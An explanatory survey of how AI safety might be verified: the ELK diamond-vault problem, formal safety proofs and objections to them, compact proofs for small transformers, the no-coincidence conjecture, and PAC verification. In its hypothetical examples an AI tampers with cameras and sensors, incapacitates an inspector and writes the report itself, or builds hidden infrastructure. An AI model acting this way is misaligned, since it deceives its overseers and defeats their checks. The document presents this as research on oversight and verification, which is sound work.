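### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a plan can pass every check people make and still fail. In its example, an AI controls a vault full of complicated machinery and has to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery.

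1. A prediction model takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video gets a high rating.

Many of these sequences are too complicated to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. One sequence might stop a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake in its place, or make the camera show an old picture. All of these produce the same video, so they get the same rating. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want to deceive anyone, because the search only looks for actions that lead to good-looking videos.

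The vault's owner could install more cameras or send someone to look inside. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI could tamper with them too. In the worst case, it could incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself. If the AI can interfere with every observation, the owner has no equivalent of the sum-check protocol's final step, in which the verifier evaluates the polynomial for itself.

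The prediction model must represent the tampering, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can only train it on cases where they know the answer. A reporter could get all of these right either by translating what the model represents about the diamond or by working out what a person watching the video would believe. The two kinds of reporter give different answers only when the video misleads people. People can't label those cases correctly, so they can't tell from the training data which kind they have.

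In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. For every training method its researchers had thought of, they could describe a model that would give clearly wrong answers "despite knowing better". This is a demanding standard, and some of the methods might work on real systems. ARC outlined another approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The model usually predicts that the diamond will appear on camera because the diamond stays in the vault. The approach is to identify this usual reason and raise an alarm if the model makes the same prediction for a different one. People would not need to understand the AI's plan, but someone or something would have to work out the reasons behind its predictions.

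### Safety proofs from an untrusted AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* that a powerful AI should supply software together with a proof that it is safe. The AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, which can be short. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has 300 lines. People would decide on the specification with help from AI. The proposal extends proof-carrying code from computer memory to drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI, which would not operate without a valid proof.

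Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the software in use will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks are exceptionally good at learning but have no special advantage once training is over. This is the most speculative part of the plan, since nobody has rewritten a large language model as ordinary code.

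They also argue that only a proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate the property, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is true if checking every possible state counts as a proof. But such a proof could be too long for any computer to write down, so a system can be safe even if nobody can ever prove it.

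Dalrymple and colleagues divide a safety guarantee into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, where people can read and understand the proof. It treats level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs, because people "need not understand the system or proof", only the checker.

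A proof can cover everything an AI will ever do, even if nobody understands the AI. In an invented example, an AI decides how much of a drug a pump gives a patient each hour.

- World model: the patient's body removes 20 per cent of the drug each hour, and the pump then adds a dose u. A level of c therefore becomes 0.8c + u.
- Specification: the level must never exceed 10 units.
- Safeguard: a simple device between the AI and the pump limits each dose to 2 units.

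If the level is at most 10 now, it will be at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 after the next dose. The same reasoning applies to every later dose, so a level that starts at or below 10 never exceeds 10, whatever the AI decides.

The proof doesn't cover a patient with weak kidneys, whose body removes only 10 per cent of the drug each hour. If the AI gave this patient 2 units every hour, the level would climb towards 20. The world model could instead allow any rate from 10 to 30 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach to human behaviour, where the verifier has to cover every behaviour in a set. With the wider range of rates, the device would have to limit each dose to 1 unit, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and some patients might get too little of the drug. The specification allows this, and even a pump that delivered nothing would satisfy it. People can rely on the proof without understanding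 the AI, but they need to understand the drug and the patient.

In more complicated settings, an AI may have to write the world model too. Dalrymple and colleagues want experts to be able to audit this model, but they recognise that an accurate model of human behaviour may be hard to interpret. An expert who approves an AI's description of the world because it looks right is in a similar position to the owner of the vault.

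They also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a guarantee can account for uncertainty. If the world model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000, this bound is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but less than 1 per cent for 50,000, so a system that runs for years would need an extremely accurate model.

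They also respond that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires that sufficiently accurate models of the world be possible. But the AI's model may be as hard to understand as the AI itself. In the vault example, the prediction model is very accurate, and the owner still can't tell where the diamond is.

### Objections from the physical world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the threats that matter most involve the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the code was free of certain faults, but not that the landing would succeed or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according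 to one analysis, software accounts for around 20 per cent of the risk. By these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might harm it over several years. A simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body. When Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1,400 terabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likened the requirements of the biological proposals to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

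Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, which might have hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Checking this could require taking the machine apart. The same question arises for a chatbot running on a remote computer, but a protocol for delegated computation could confirm which model produced an output.

One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked an unrealistic version of the proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires recognising those pathogens but not simulating a human body. However, Tegmark and Omohundro did write about AI systems that would design only molecules that were provably safe for people, so Dickson was criticising an idea that had actually been put forward. The narrower guarantee about the synthesiser is much more practical,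 but it wouldn't stop an AI from designing a pathogen that the guarantee doesn't cover.

In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that general results like Rice's theorem don't apply because engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove and don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He said he mainly wants to protect the infrastructure AI could attack, including software, cryptography and hardware. He added that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday phenomena.

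*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor problem compared with missing information about ordinary things. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with a perfect theory of physics, nobody could determine whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. The proof about the drug pump fails because of a patient's kidneys, even if physics never changes.

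Another commenter distinguished between protecting a program and protecting the rest of the world from it. A programmer can describe precisely what a program should do and prove that no attack will make it do anything else. But to prove that the program will never harm another system, the programmer would have to list all the ways other systems can be harmed. For example, a sequence of normal-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet. Proofs are therefore more promising as a defence against AI than as evidence that an AI is harmless. Even the defence would be incomplete, because an AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight, which Omohundro said was a serious concern.

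Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour is fundamental, partly because even simple versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. A powerful AI could help with this by supplying certificates, which can be checked quickly. The lack of a specification is a more serious problem, because no amount of computing power can supply one.

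By 2026, AI had become very good at the part of the plan that needs proofs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had listed writing verified code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps, and the best system they cited could prove 82.6 per cent of a set of Metamath theorems. Three years later, Claude had helped to produce both the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and con-leche, a proof checker with its own proof of soundness. There has been no comparable breakthrough in describing the world or defining harm. Verified operating-system kernels exist, but their guarantees cover what happens inside a computer. The leading AI models are still neural networks, and their developers judge their safety mainly by testing them.

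### Whether short proofs require insight

A proof about a neural network is useful only if it is practical to check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of the roughly 17 million possible inputs.

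Anyone can prove how accurate such a network is, without understanding how it works, by running it on every input. This takes about 140 trillion operations and is feasible only because the inputs are so short. A language model that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to test.

Gross and colleagues then examined the weights of one network to find out how it works. It pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number that gets the most attention. The other networks work the same way. Knowing this helped the researchers write shorter proofs.

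One of these proofs uses the fact that the network forms a weighted average of information about its inputs. Roughly speaking, if the network is right for inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right for certain mixtures of those inputs. For example, to cover the input 10, 25, 40, 30, it is enough to check inputs that contain only 40, 30 and 10 and inputs that contain only 40, 30 and 25. A still shorter proof also uses the fact that the network gives little weight to numbers well below the largest. It groups these numbers together and assumes the worst about their effect.

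| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the shorter proofs guarantee less. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and found that shorter ones tended to rely on a more complete explanation of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

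The main obstacle was noise, meaning small effects in the network that followed no pattern they could find. In practice these effects mostly cancel out or don't matter, but a proof must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. One proof guaranteed only about 0.0003 per cent accuracy for networks that almost never make a mistake. These networks have a single layer. Noise can build up from layer to layer, so the method may not work for large language models, which have many layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens.

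*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations of neural networks. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guarantee, then check how strong the guarantee is and how much computation it needs. The paper lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further examples of the method.

These results suggest that checking with little computation depends on insight into the network, but only the proof's writer needs it. The checker just carries out a calculation. An AI could work out how a network functions and write a short proof, and people could rely on the proof without understanding the network.

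### The no-coincidence conjecture

A network's good behaviour can have a short proof only if there is some reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics has an explanation. In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from simple logic gates and produce each output from exactly one input.

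Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1/2ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so there would be about 2ⁿ exceptions to P on average. For n = 10, that is 1,024 exceptions, and the chance of having none, and therefore having property P, is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

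According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a circuit C and a string π, whose length is polynomial in the size of C, such that:

- for every circuit C with the property P, there is some π for which V accepts;
- for at least 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V accepts.

The string π serves as an explanation. For example, if a circuit always flips its last bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in 1, so the circuit has the property P. In this case, π could identify the gates responsible, and V could check them quickly.

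V may wrongly accept some circuits, so its acceptance doesn't prove that a circuit has property P. The conjecture would be much stronger if V had to reject every circuit without P. It would then require a short certificate whenever no input of a certain kind exists, and most complexity theorists doubt that such certificates always exist.

The conjecture conflicts with the idea that an AI's behaviour could be beyond any explanation. If it is true, any circuit with the property P has it for a reason that is reasonably short and quick to check. A network that behaves well on all of its 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs would be a similar coincidence, although the conjecture doesn't cover that case directly. Yampolskiy's compression argument shows that some strings have no shorter description, but most of these are unremarkable, so they don't need an explanation in this sense.

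The conjecture is compatible with Yampolskiy's claim of incomprehensibility. A string of polynomial length could have billions of characters, and V could check it even if no person could follow it. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone, including an AI, could find π in a reasonable time. Neyman proposed the conjecture as a research problem and did not prove it.

### Checking a learned system with data

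In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) apply interactive proofs to machine learning, where the verifier can collect examples of correct behaviour but has no formula for it. They define PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification.

A prover claims to have found a good rule h for labelling examples, such as a rule for deciding from a blood test whether a patient is ill. L(h) is the probability that h gives the wrong label to a random example, and L* is the lowest error probability that any rule in a given class can achieve. The verifier should accept h only if

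L(h) ≤ αL* + ε

where α is at least 1 and ε is a small margin. Completeness and soundness must both hold with high probability, and soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

The verifier can estimate L(h) by trying the rule on a few hundred random examples. Estimating L* is harder, because it depends on how well other rules do. A rule that is wrong 15 per cent of the time could be excellent or poor compared with them.

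For simple rules, the prover can supply a certificate that no other rule does much better. Suppose every rule in the class counts a patient as ill if a blood test result is above some cut-off. The prover points out that 10 per cent of patients are ill but have a result below 40, while another 10 per cent are healthy but have a result above 60. A rule that recognises any of these ill patients must have a cut-off below 40, so it gets all of these healthy patients wrong, and any other rule misses all of these ill patients. Every rule therefore misclassifies at least 10 per cent of patients. The verifier can confirm the two percentages with a modest number of examples, and then knows that a rule with 11 per cent errors is close to the best.

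If there are d groups of patients, each with its own cut-off, learning the rules takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Verifying them takes only about √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the verifier accepts an error up to about twice the minimum. For a million groups, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million. But Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class of rules for which verification takes about as many examples as learning.

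One proposal is to use PAC verification to check an AI before switching it on. Developers could ask many people to rate examples of possible behaviour, and the AI's prover would then have to show that the AI's behaviour is nearly as good as possible according to those ratings. This would not require a formal definition of human preferences, which is an important advantage over safety proofs.

However, the guarantee covers average performance, and a safety claim has to cover rare disasters too. An AI that causes a disaster in one in a million cases has an excellent average, but if it handles a billion requests a day, it will cause about a thousand disasters daily. Developers could count disasters as much worse than other mistakes, but they would still need about three million random examples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. The examples must also resemble the situations the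 AI will face later. If people rate behaviour by how it looks, they may rate an AI highly even when it has let someone steal the diamond.

Developers could also try to catch rare failures with a separate program that screens the AI's inputs and outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient program of this kind can do so reliably for every model.
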